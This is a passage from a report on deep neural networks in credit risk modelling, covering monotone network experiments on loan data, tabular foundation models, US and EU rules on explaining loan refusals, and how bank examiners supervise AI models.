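The first is a decaying total, in which each month's contribution is multiplied by α (between 0 and 1) every month. Multiplying the total by 1 − α turns it into a decaying average. The second is the running maximum, which permanently retains the value from the worst month. After the last month, the network calculates the score F(e_T, m_T). The network learns α and the functions g₁, g₂ and F during training. None of the three functions can fall as its inputs rise, so the score is monotone in every month's exposure.

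Suppose α is 0.5 and both g's leave their input unchanged. A borrower who used 90 percent of the limit four months ago and 20 percent in each month since has a decaying total of about 46 and a maximum of 90. A borrower with the same four figures in reverse order has a total of 107.5 and the same maximum. The score can therefore penalize a recent peak more than an old one while still counting the old one.

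The standard version has only 548 weights. It counts as deep mainly because the calculation passes through one step for every month.

### Artificial histories

Tan first tested the network on simulated 24-month histories, with defaults generated from formulas in which more exposure never lowers risk. Because the data were simulated, the best possible AUC was known. Tan compared the monotone network with two unconstrained recurrent networks on five such formulas. Its average AUC was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0038 higher than theirs, and no 95 percent confidence interval included a loss greater than 0.0017. The monotone network never moved the score the wrong way, while the unconstrained networks did so in about 40 percent of tests, some of which were designed to find violations.

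A version with four weights lost 0.0093 on one formula because it could represent only straight lines, while the true effect levelled off. The loss disappeared with 84 weights.

The five formulas favour the network because each calculates risk from a decaying total, a maximum or both. Tan also wrote formulas that depend on other aspects of the history, and added a stronger competitor, boosted trees that receive the 24 monthly values as separate columns with a plus on each.

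| What default depends on | Monotone network | Monotone trees | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of bad months | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Early months only | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| Lowest month | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.784 |

The network loses accuracy because two numbers cannot capture everything that matters about a history. Monotonicity cannot explain the shortfall, since the trees are monotone too. Adding the right third number, such as the longest run of bad months, raises the network's AUC to the best possible or very close to it, but the developer has to know which number to add.

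Trees did worse than networks when conditions moved far outside the training data. Tan multiplied every exposure in the test data by eight. Boosted trees using hand-made features, such as three-month averages, then gave about a quarter of the borrowers the same maximum score, and their AUC fell from 0.85 to below 0.80. The recurrent network reached 0.815, and a simple monotone network using the hand-made features did best, with 0.848. A lender worried about extreme conditions might gain more from replacing its trees with a simple monotone network than from using a recurrent network to learn new summaries of the monthly history.

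### Five real datasets

In the second paper, Tan used data on American Express cards, two datasets from the consumer lender Home Credit, and mortgages from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee US home loans. In these tests, the network supplies extra features to boosted trees, which make the final prediction. The results therefore show what a network adds to trees, not whether it could replace them.

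In Tan's main comparisons, both models must follow the same monotonicity rule. A lender can already build a monotone model from monthly data by calculating averages and maxima by hand and giving each a positive monotonicity constraint in boosted trees. Comparing a monotone network with an unconstrained one ignores this option, so Tan asks how much the learned features add to a model that is already monotone. The one exception to the rule favours the existing model, which may also use the volatility of each history without a sign constraint.

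The larger Home Credit dataset shows both how much accuracy the constraints lose and how much the network adds. The table gives results for randomly chosen test cases. In the last row, a small model has condensed each of 13 kinds of event history into a single auditable number.

| Features the trees may use | AUC without the network | Change from adding the network |
|---|---|---|
| All 229 columns, no signs | 0.814 | −0.001 |
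| All 229 columns, signs on 147 | 0.809 | 0.000 |
| Only the 147 columns with signs | 0.801 | 0.000 |
| 13 summaries, all with signs | 0.646 | +0.041 |

Imposing the signs lowers accuracy by 0.005, and dropping the columns that have no clear sign lowers it by another 0.008. Condensing everything into 13 summaries reduces it far more than either. The network helps only when the summaries are used, adding 0.026 to 0.041 depending on the random seeds, which recovers about a quarter of the drop at best. A lender that can use the 147 signed columns would do much better to use them without the network.

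American Express data show a similar pattern on a different measure, the average of the Gini coefficient and the share of defaulters among the riskiest 4 percent of customers. Adding the network's features to 188 unconstrained columns produced no gain that Tan could distinguish from chance in a random sample of customers. Adding them to 15 auditable summaries raised the measure by 0.004 to 0.005, about 5 percent of what the lender lost by using only summaries. But the unconstrained model's score moved in the unexpected direction in 9 to 15 percent of tests.

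No supervisor discussed in earlier sections limits a bank to such summaries, so the largest gains arise under a restriction that few lenders face. The network is also useful only when it has many interacting histories. It added no accuracy on the smaller Home Credit dataset, where it had only two histories (days late and shortfall on each instalment), even with 291,643 clients.

The gains may also not last. Home Credit ran a public competition that scored models on hidden data from later weeks. The score rewards good ranking and penalises ranking that worsens over time. On one part of the hidden data, adding the network's features to the summaries lowered the score from 0.209 to 0.044.

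### Loans made before the financial crisis

The mortgage data are a harder test of whether a model stays accurate over time. Tan trained the model on Fannie Mae loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested it on loans made from 2007 to 2009. One year into each loan, the model predicts whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind in the next two years. Borrowers fell that far behind on 1.3 percent of the loans from 2004 and 9.8 percent of those from 2007.

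The basic network failed. Whether it helped or hurt depended on the random seed. Tan then let the economy influence how the network remembers:

eₜ = a(zₜ)·eₜ₋₁ + c(zₜ)·g(xₜ)

Here zₜ contains the unemployment rate and the recent change in house prices. In a downturn, the network can give a late payment more weight (a larger c) and make its effect last longer (an a closer to 1). Monotonicity holds for any non-negative functions a and c, because one borrower's exposure does not change the unemployment rate.

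The total would not necessarily rise with exposure if the borrower's own exposure controlled how much of the earlier months the network retained. Tan gives the example e₂ = σ(−x₂)·x₁ + x₂, where e₂ is the total after two months, x₁ and x₂ are the monthly exposures, and σ is the logistic function. A higher exposure in the second month reduces the weight on the first. With x₁ = 100, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the total from 50 to about 28. In ordinary recurrent networks, inputs often control memory in this way.

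With the economic series, the network raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021 from a baseline of 0.857. Tan then set the design and the standard for success before repeating the test on Freddie Mac loans, and found a gain of 0.006 to 0.013 with all five seeds. The second range is more trustworthy because Tan added three of the five Fannie Mae seeds after seeing the first results.

Reproducing the gain takes some care. Each of these figures comes from averaging five boosted-tree models. With only one boosted-tree model, the network made the predictions clearly worse in three of ten Fannie Mae runs. How the economic data enter the model also matters. When Tan gave the same two series to the trees as ordinary columns, the AUC fell by 0.002, probably because trees trained in a boom had no useful thresholds for 10 percent unemployment.

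Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing loans made in different years. The network learned that similar payment histories mean more risk in a bad economy, which helps it rank a 2007 loan against a 2009 loan. Tan found no clear evidence that it ranked loans from the same year better. A lender choosing among this week's applicants would therefore benefit less than the AUC suggests, though the lender might still use the network's estimates to decide how many to approve.

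During the pandemic, the gain was about 0.005 for Fannie Mae and too small to distinguish from zero for Freddie Mac. Many borrowers were allowed to postpone payments then, which changed what the records counted as late. Tan acknowledges that two economic shocks are not enough to predict how the method would do in a third. Tan registered the study plans in a public code repository rather than with an outside body, and recommends outside registration for future work.

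### Defaults avoided at a fixed approval rate

Tan translates the Fannie Mae gain into avoided defaults. If a lender approves the 80 percent of the 134,556 crisis loans with the lowest estimated risk, 160 of every 10,000 approved loans default without the network, compared with 139 to 150 with it, depending on the seed. An AUC gain of 0.015 to 0.021 therefore means about 9 to 21 fewer defaults per 10,000 approvals.

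The two models make different decisions on only 3.4 to 4.8 percent of the loans. Of the loans that only the model with the network approves, 3.3 to 4.4 percent default, compared with 5.5 to 7.2 percent of the loans that only the other model approves.

The first section uses figures of $150 profit per repaid loan and $1,500 loss per default, so replacing a defaulter with somebody who repays is worth $1,650. At those figures, the network would earn the lender about $15,000 to $34,000 more per 10,000 loans, or 1 to 3 percent of its profit on them. That might justify the work for a very large lender, but a small one could easily spend more than it gained on validating the network.

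The benefit shrinks if the lender approves more people. At a 90 percent approval rate, the result ranges from slightly more defaults to about six fewer per 10,000. The exercise is also somewhat artificial, because the lenders had already made these loans a year before the model scored them. Because the same cut-off applies to all three years of loans, some of the avoided defaults probably come from refusing more loans in the worst year rather than from choosing better among applicants within each year.

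### Networks trained before they see a loan

Without sign constraints, deep networks have recently caught up with boosted trees on ordinary credit data. In a 2021 benchmark, Gunnarsson and colleagues found that deep networks were no better than boosting on such data and argued that their promise lay in sources such as text. Tabular foundation models have changed this. These are transformers trained in advance on a huge variety of tables, many of them artificial. The bank supplies a table of past loans with their outcomes, followed by a new applicant, and the model predicts the applicant's outcome without further training.

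*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the boosting program CatBoost. Every deep network that learned only from the loans ranked below CatBoost. Foundation models took the top four places, although some older ones were among the weakest methods.

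Their advantage is greatest when data are scarce. In a separate experiment, Baesens and colleagues cut nine of the larger datasets down to various sizes and ran every method with its default settings.

| Loans available | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | |

A gain of 0.023 might be attractive to a bank starting a new loan product, but the bank would have to calibrate TabPFN-3's predictions before using them to set prices. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right.

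These results do not measure how much accuracy a constrained network would add, because none of the 33 methods is a network designed to be monotone. The lead of 0.014 could grow or shrink if TabPFN-3 and CatBoost had to obey the same sign constraints. Foundation models also pose an unusual problem for validators because the table of past loans is part of the input. Adding last month's loans can change how the model treats a late payment even if its weights stay the same, so the bank would have to recheck the feature effects every time it updated the table.

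### Raw transaction histories

Deep networks are most likely to have a real advantage over boosted trees when the data are a long list of individual transactions. Boosted trees need a fixed set of columns, so someone must choose in advance which averages and counts to calculate. A transformer can take the list itself as input and learn which purchases, payments and sequences matter. Tan cites earlier studies of loan applications and mortgages in which recurrent and convolutional networks using transaction histories beat models with hand-made features.

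*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) provides the most relevant recent result. It compares a transformer trained on transaction histories with boosted trees at predicting credit default. The transformer improved the AUC by 1.25 percent, about three times the typical gain from a new model that significantly affects the business. If that percentage is relative and the baseline AUC was 0.75, the gain is about 0.009. This is smaller than the best foundation model's average lead over CatBoost, but it was measured on a lender's own default data, and the work led to a model in production.

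*TRUST-SCF* (2026) uses a transformer to predict how many days late each repayment will be in supply-chain finance, where companies borrow against trade invoices. Its main comparison includes other networks that read sequences but leaves out boosted trees, because trees would need hand-made features such as the average recent delay. This keeps the comparison between networks simple, but lenders already calculate such features, so it doesn't show whether they would gain anything by switching to the transformer.

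Giving a transformer the right signs is also difficult. Its central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of the items in a list, with weights that depend on the items and add up to one. Suppose it gives equal weight to an old delay with a severity of 10 and a recent one with a severity of 1, for an average of 5.5. If the recent delay worsens to 2 and receives 70 percent of the weight, the average falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The estimated risk goes down even though the borrower's record has become worse. Tan excludes attention from the monotone network for this reason.

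Many transactions have no obvious effect on the risk of default. For example, nobody knows whether buying more groceries should raise or lower it. A lender could therefore let a transformer process the transactions without constraints, feed late payments and card use into a separate monotone network, and add the two outputs. This would guarantee that a late payment never lowers the predicted risk only if late payments left no trace in the transactions. If the history includes late fees, a missed payment also changes the transformer's output, and that change could outweigh the increase from the monotone network. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to remove the late fees and any other transactions that reveal a late payment, and lose whatever accuracy they provided.

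## What must a refused borrower be told, and can a deep network supply it?

A US lender that refuses somebody credit must give the specific main reasons, and these must describe factors that its model used. A lender can calculate a plausible list of factors for any deep network, but showing that the list is right is harder, because the ranking depends on whom the lender compares the borrower with and on how it divides up effects that several factors produce together. A monotone network avoids the worst errors, but the lender must still make both choices.

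### The duty in US law

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that refuses credit to either state its reasons in writing or tell the applicant that they can request the reasons within 60 days. The lender has the same choice when it closes an account or worsens the terms. A company with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

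The reasons must be specific. A lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the passing score, even though that is what happened in an automated decision. It has to state the factors behind the score.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". There is no fixed number, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

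Lenders can use the sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, one of which has a checklist of 23 common reasons and a space for others. But they are not allowed to tick the closest reason if the model used something else. The checklist doesn't include the share of a card limit in use, so a lender with the three-feature scorecard from the first section would have to write it in when it was a reason for refusal.

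The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second duty when the decision relies on a credit report. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the lender must disclose any credit score it used, the key factors that lowered that score, and the agency that supplied the report. It must list the factors in order of importance, generally no more than four. It must also tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. The key factors explain the credit score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy Regulation B. A lender that feeds a FICO score into its own network may therefore have to give the applicant two different lists, one explaining the score and one explaining the refusal.

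Human review complicates the notice further. If a network's score falls in a grey band that leads to neither approval nor refusal, and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons given must come from both the network and the employee's review.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB has twice explained how these rules apply to complex models, and has since withdrawn both explanations. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

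*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives examples of reasons that would probably be too vague. One is "insufficient projected income" when a model refuses somebody because of their profession. Another is "purchasing history" when a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. The circular says the lender should name the type of shop or goods.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), written by industry lawyers, argues that the CFPB was asking for more detail than Regulation B requires. The objection has some merit for the shopping example, because "purchasing history" does describe a factor, and the CFPB relied partly on a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint, which is an allegation, not a ruling. The objection is much weaker for the profession example, because the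 commentary requires the lender to describe what it scored, and a model that scores profession has not scored projected income.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

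The borrower's rights have not changed, because the circulars created no legal duties and took most of their content from the regulation and its commentary. The amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 did not change the notice rules either, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lawsuit seeks to overturn those amendments, but its outcome would not change the notice rules.

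The instruction to validate explanation methods also appears in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report on its examinations that is not on the list of withdrawn guidance. In any case, lenders must describe the factors accurately, and a lender probably cannot know whether it has done so without testing the method.

### Compared with whom?

Explaining a refusal means comparing the applicant with others. If nearly every applicant has used half of their credit card limit, that does not explain why the lender refused this one. The CFPB therefore suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The lender may average the scores of applicants who just passed or of all applicants.

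The choice of baseline, the average borrower with whom the applicant is compared, can change the answer even for the simplest model. Suppose each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default, and using the full credit limit rather than none of it adds 2. The applicant has two late payments and uses 80 percent of their limit. Each factor's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

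| Baseline | Late payments | Card use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just passed: 1 late payment, 30% of limit | 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 | 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0 | Card use |
| All applicants: 0.1 late payments, 50% of limit | 0.5 × (2 − 0.1) = 0.95 | 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 | Late payments |

If there were only two factors, the applicant would probably see both on the notice, but with more factors the baseline can determine which ones appear. Suppose three other factors each add 0.8 relative to either baseline, and the lender gives four reasons. Late payments rank fifth and are left off the notice if the baseline is applicants who just passed, while card use is left off if the baseline is all applicants.

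Both notices would follow a method the CFPB accepts, even though the lender may not omit a principal reason. The sample notice for scoring systems gives the reasons applicants did not score well "compared with other applicants", but does not specify which ones.

Applicants who narrowly passed seem a better baseline than the average of all applicants, which includes people the lender also refused. Refused applicants want to know what separates them from people who got the loan. The lender should choose its baseline before it sees the resulting notices, because otherwise it could pick the one that keeps an embarrassing factor off the list.

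### When factors interact

The CFPB's two comparisons require a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides these scores, and so does an additive network, where the lender can read each factor's contribution off a curve. An ordinary deep network produces a single score for the whole application, so the lender has to decide how to divide it among the factors.

Suppose a network takes late payments, card use and recent credit applications as inputs. Relative to the baseline, the applicant's high card use alone adds 1.0 to the log-odds, the late payments alone add 0.5 and the recent applications add 0.8. The combination of late payments and high card use adds another 0.8. The lender could calculate each factor's contribution in at least three ways.

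| Method | Card use | Late payments | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the baseline and change one factor to the applicant's value | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Start from the applicant and change one factor to the baseline value | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value, the average over all orders | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the method in the top row selects card use and recent applications, while the other two select card use and late payments. All three methods use the same baseline. No effect has the wrong sign, so this disagreement could occur in a network that is monotone by construction.

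The baseline is also harder to define for a network. The average borrower might have 0.1 late payments, which no real borrower has. This does not matter in a linear model, because comparing the applicant with the average borrower gives the same result as comparing them with every borrower and averaging the results. In a network, the two methods can give different results.

The CFPB accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of its own methods. For an additive model, Shapley values averaged over all applicants give the same result as the CFPB's comparison with all applicants, so a lender can reasonably argue that they extend this comparison to networks. But an ordinary network doesn't score each factor separately, so nobody can calculate the CFPB's version for it and check how similar the results are.

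A reversed effect is worse than an ambiguous one because it can make a stated reason for refusal false. In the small network from earlier sections, an applicant with a full card has an estimated risk of 26.9 percent with no late payments and 18.2 percent with one. A lender that refuses anyone above 10 percent would refuse the applicant in either case. If it chose its reasons using Shapley values measured from an empty card, its notice to the applicant with one late payment would list that payment as a reason, even though the estimated risk would have been higher without it.

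If the cut-off were 20 percent, the lender would refuse the applicant with the clean record and approve the one who had paid late. The clean record would be a real reason for the refusal. Since the lender need not explain how a factor counted, it could give "payment history" as the reason, which would be accurate but incomplete. The applicant would naturally conclude that the lender had found late payments, and might waste weeks looking for an error in their credit report.

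### What examiners found in January 2025

CFPB examiners reviewed how several auto lenders chose the reasons for their notices. The lenders used machine-learning credit models, some with more than a thousand input variables. According to *Supervisory Highlights*, the examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law when a decision rested on the model's score, and had not validated that their method of selecting reasons was accurate.

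The examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time.

The CFPB found that the lenders had no good evidence that the reasons they gave borrowers were true, but it doesn't report that any particular borrower received a false one. It also doesn't name the lenders, their types of model or their explanation methods. The lack of evidence may be easy to fix for some models and very hard for others.

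A lender whose model uses a thousand variables must also group them before it can write a readable notice. Ten variables describing card balances might add 0.1 each to an applicant's log-odds. None would appear on a list of the main individual variables, but together they add 1.0 and could be the main reason for the refusal. A test of the method therefore has to cover the grouping as well as the calculation.

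A lender could start by replacing the stated factors with their baseline values for each refused applicant and checking whether this lowers the estimated risk more than replacing other factors does. This test, similar to one Blattner and Spiess used, would expose a bad tool, but the lender could not use it to determine which baseline is correct.

The examiners also faulted the auto lenders for keeping any variable that seemed to add accuracy without measuring how much it added, and for not properly checking beforehand whether variables could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. At credit card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners used open-source software to build alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well, and ordered the lenders to search for such alternatives.

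That last order would be unlikely today. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau no longer looks for unintended discriminatory effects in its supervision and concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The order to validate reasons for refusal has a firmer basis because it rests on the part of Regulation B that did not change. Lenders also answer to state attorneys general and bank supervisors, who can enforce parts of federal consumer law.

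NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) describes criticism by the advocacy group Better Markets, which argues that the OCC's November framework ignores the risk that AI models will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, as well as independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives borrowers most of that guarantee. The audits would add more, because a borrower who receives a plausible but false reason has almost no way to discover that it is false.

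### Rights in Europe and Colorado

In the European Union, several overlapping laws give borrowers rights to an explanation. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It also entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided who owes this information when a lender buys its scores (case C-634/21). After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked the German credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and treated the weights as a trade secret. The court ruled that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, borrowers could be left without an explanation, because the bureau could say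 it had decided nothing and the bank could say it did not know how the score worked.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

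This suits deep networks surprisingly well. Publishing a network's weights would fail the test, but a lender can rerun the network with different data to see how the result would have changed. The answer is exact for that network and needs neither a baseline nor a way of dividing up interactions. National courts still decide whether such an answer is sufficient in a given case.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, is more specific to lending. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and EU countries must apply it through national law from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. US law provides no comparable right to a review.

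Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. The lender must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so for most consumer loans it may add little.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A list of a thousand inputs does not show which ones mattered. But it could reveal an error that a notice listing only "card use" might not, such as the missing card limit described in the first section.

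### Truer reasons, or only more plausible ones?

Suppose a network counts a clean payment record against people whose credit cards are at their limits. The lender could program its notices to leave out this reason, but the commentary forbids that if it was a principal reason for the refusal. A network constrained to be monotone in payment history never counts a clean record against anyone, so the lender has no such reason to leave out. The constraint makes the reasons more plausible by changing the model, without making the notices less accurate.

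Monotonicity also prevents the Shapley calculation from giving late payments as a reason for refusal when they lowered the estimated risk. If the applicant has more late payments than the baseline, every step in the calculation that switches to the higher number raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged. This holds only for features with a required sign, and five of the eight features in Koklev's Lending Club data had none.

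The monotonicity constraint does not determine which reasons were the main ones. In one of Chen and Ye's monotone networks, a first payment 30–59 days late adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default, and in the other it adds 1.7. Suppose an applicant has one such payment, and their card use adds 1.2 in both networks. The main reason would be card use under the first network and the late payment under the second, although the two predict almost equally well.

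Each notice would accurately describe the network behind it, which is all Regulation B requires. But the applicant will probably read the notice as a statement about their finances, and the two rankings cannot both describe those finances correctly.

### Would changing the stated factor change the decision?

The CFPB says one purpose of the notice is to help people improve their credit. But Regulation B does not require that fixing a stated problem would have led to approval, and often it would not have.

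The earlier applicant, with two late payments and 80 percent card use, has log-odds of 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, leaving out the starting value, which is the same for everyone. A lender that approves only people with 1.15 or less would refuse this applicant.

| Change | Log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | Refuse |
| Card use falls to 30% | 1.6 | Refuse |
| Both late payments disappear | 1.6 | Refuse |
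| Card use falls to 30% and one late payment disappears | 1.1 | Approve |
| Card use falls to 5% | 1.1 | Approve |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, the main reason for the refusal is card use. But if the applicant pays their card down to 30 percent of its limit, the average for that group, the lender will refuse them again, because they would have to get below 7.5 percent. When the comparison is with all applicants, the main reason is late payments. The applicant cannot undo these and can only wait for them to matter less. Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant cannot learn from either notice what to do.

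Interactions can make this worse. A monotone network might add 2 to the log-odds if an applicant has several late payments or a nearly full card, but nothing more if both are true. For an applicant with both, each factor has a Shapley value of 1, and a notice naming both would be fair. But paying off the card would not change the log-odds, because the late payments alone still add 2.

Refused borrowers may often be given accurate reasons, act on them, and still not qualify. In Blattner and Spiess's tests, improving the four factors with the largest Shapley values raised only 13 percent of refused applicants to the approval cut-off, probably partly because many were too far below it for four changes to be enough.

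A lender could add a line to the notice stating what would have been enough for approval, such as card use below 7.5 percent with everything else unchanged. This is easy to calculate for a monotone network. An applicant who would pass at 7 percent would also pass at any lower figure, so the lender only has to find one threshold. With an ordinary network, an applicant who reduced their card use further than the notice suggested could get a higher estimated risk.

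The lender would have to word the line carefully, because paying down a card may also change other inputs, such as total debt, and the lender may have retrained its network by the time the borrower applies again. Black and colleagues found that retraining can change both the decision and the factors that matter most to it. Before switching to a new network, a lender that wants borrowers to act on its notices should therefore check how many people who followed the old advice would still be refused.

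## What do examiners check, and have lenders put deep networks into use?

Examiners now routinely ask US banks where they use AI, including in lending, and how they control it. But none of the accounts in this section describes an examiner checking whether a late payment raises a neural network's estimate of risk. Some companies use neural networks in credit decisions, but the public knows little about how anyone validated them.

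### What supervisors have published

On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state agencies, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports that it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Pape adds that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks.

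That figure counts banks, not loans, and most of the largest US banks are national banks, which the OCC supervises. The part about nonbank companies may matter more for credit. The federal supervisors' April guidance covers only banking organisations, so it does not apply to an online lender that has state licences but no bank charter. State examiners can now ask such a lender a standard set of questions about AI.

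The state framework also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State examiners could therefore pay more attention to a language model that recommends loans than the federal guidance would suggest. By November, states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations for how lenders document AI use, manage its risks and protect consumers, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports.

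The OCC's November framework for its examiners has sixteen components, including data governance, testing, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. A network that underestimates defaults is a credit risk, and one that gives false reasons for refusing credit is a compliance risk, as a scorecard with the same faults would be. Examiners should adjust their review to how important a use of AI is to the bank, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

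In the OCC's example of how to rank risks, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same logic, a scorecard and a deep network that approve the same loans, with equally little human review, would belong in the same tier. This is a sensible way to measure what could go wrong, but it ignores how much harder it is to find a fault in the network. An examiner reviewing a conventional credit network has to go back to the April guidance.

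Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, favoured a lighter approach in two speeches in July 2026. In the first, she argued for less regulatory attention to low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). A week later, she said that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how to use new technology (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). The speeches do not change the guidance, and denying someone a loan is hard to describe as a low-risk use.

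A better model could plausibly widen access to credit by finding good borrowers whom a bank using a scorecard would refuse. This benefit is unusually hard to verify, because the bank's evidence is weakest for those borrowers.

The CFPB's findings from January 2025 are still the most specific that examiners have published on machine-learning credit models. WBK's *CFPB Issues Supervisory Highlights on Advanced Technologies* says they covered both approval and pricing. A commentary on LexBlog called them the bureau's "clearest directives" yet on input variables and on methods for choosing the reasons given in notices. The bureau has since stopped looking for unintended discrimination (see the previous section), so the findings are a poor guide to what its examiners would ask about input variables today.

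### What unnamed sources describe

The best account of what federal examiners ask comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in June 2026. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks, during routine examinations, to map out how they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One said that AI comes up in every examination. According to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), examiners also ask about human oversight, vendors and their subcontractors, client data, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that shut a system down. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC did not respond.

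PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) adds, citing the same Reuters account, that supervisors worry about AI systems inferring data they aren't permitted to see. It also cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office reported in May 2025 that financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws and ordinary examinations, and that some had carried out examinations focused on AI.

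By October, the reported questions had even less to do with credit models. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reports that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

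These accounts are believable because they agree with each other and with the published frameworks, but a few anonymous sources cannot show how often examiners ask a given question or what answers they accept. In June the sources said regulators wanted to understand how banks use AI and were not yet prescriptive. A bank could answer every reported question well, showing that it knows where its network is, who is responsible for it and how to switch it off, without showing that the network treats late payments correctly.

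The question about kill switches matters in lending because a bank that switches off its credit model still has to decide on that day's applications. It can't send customers to a call centre instead, as it could with a chatbot, so it needs a second model that its staff have already validated and connected to the same systems.

### Networks in use

Reuters writes that banks have extended AI to "credit underwriting" but doesn't name a bank or a type of model, so "AI" could mean either boosted trees or deep networks. A few companies have disclosed more.

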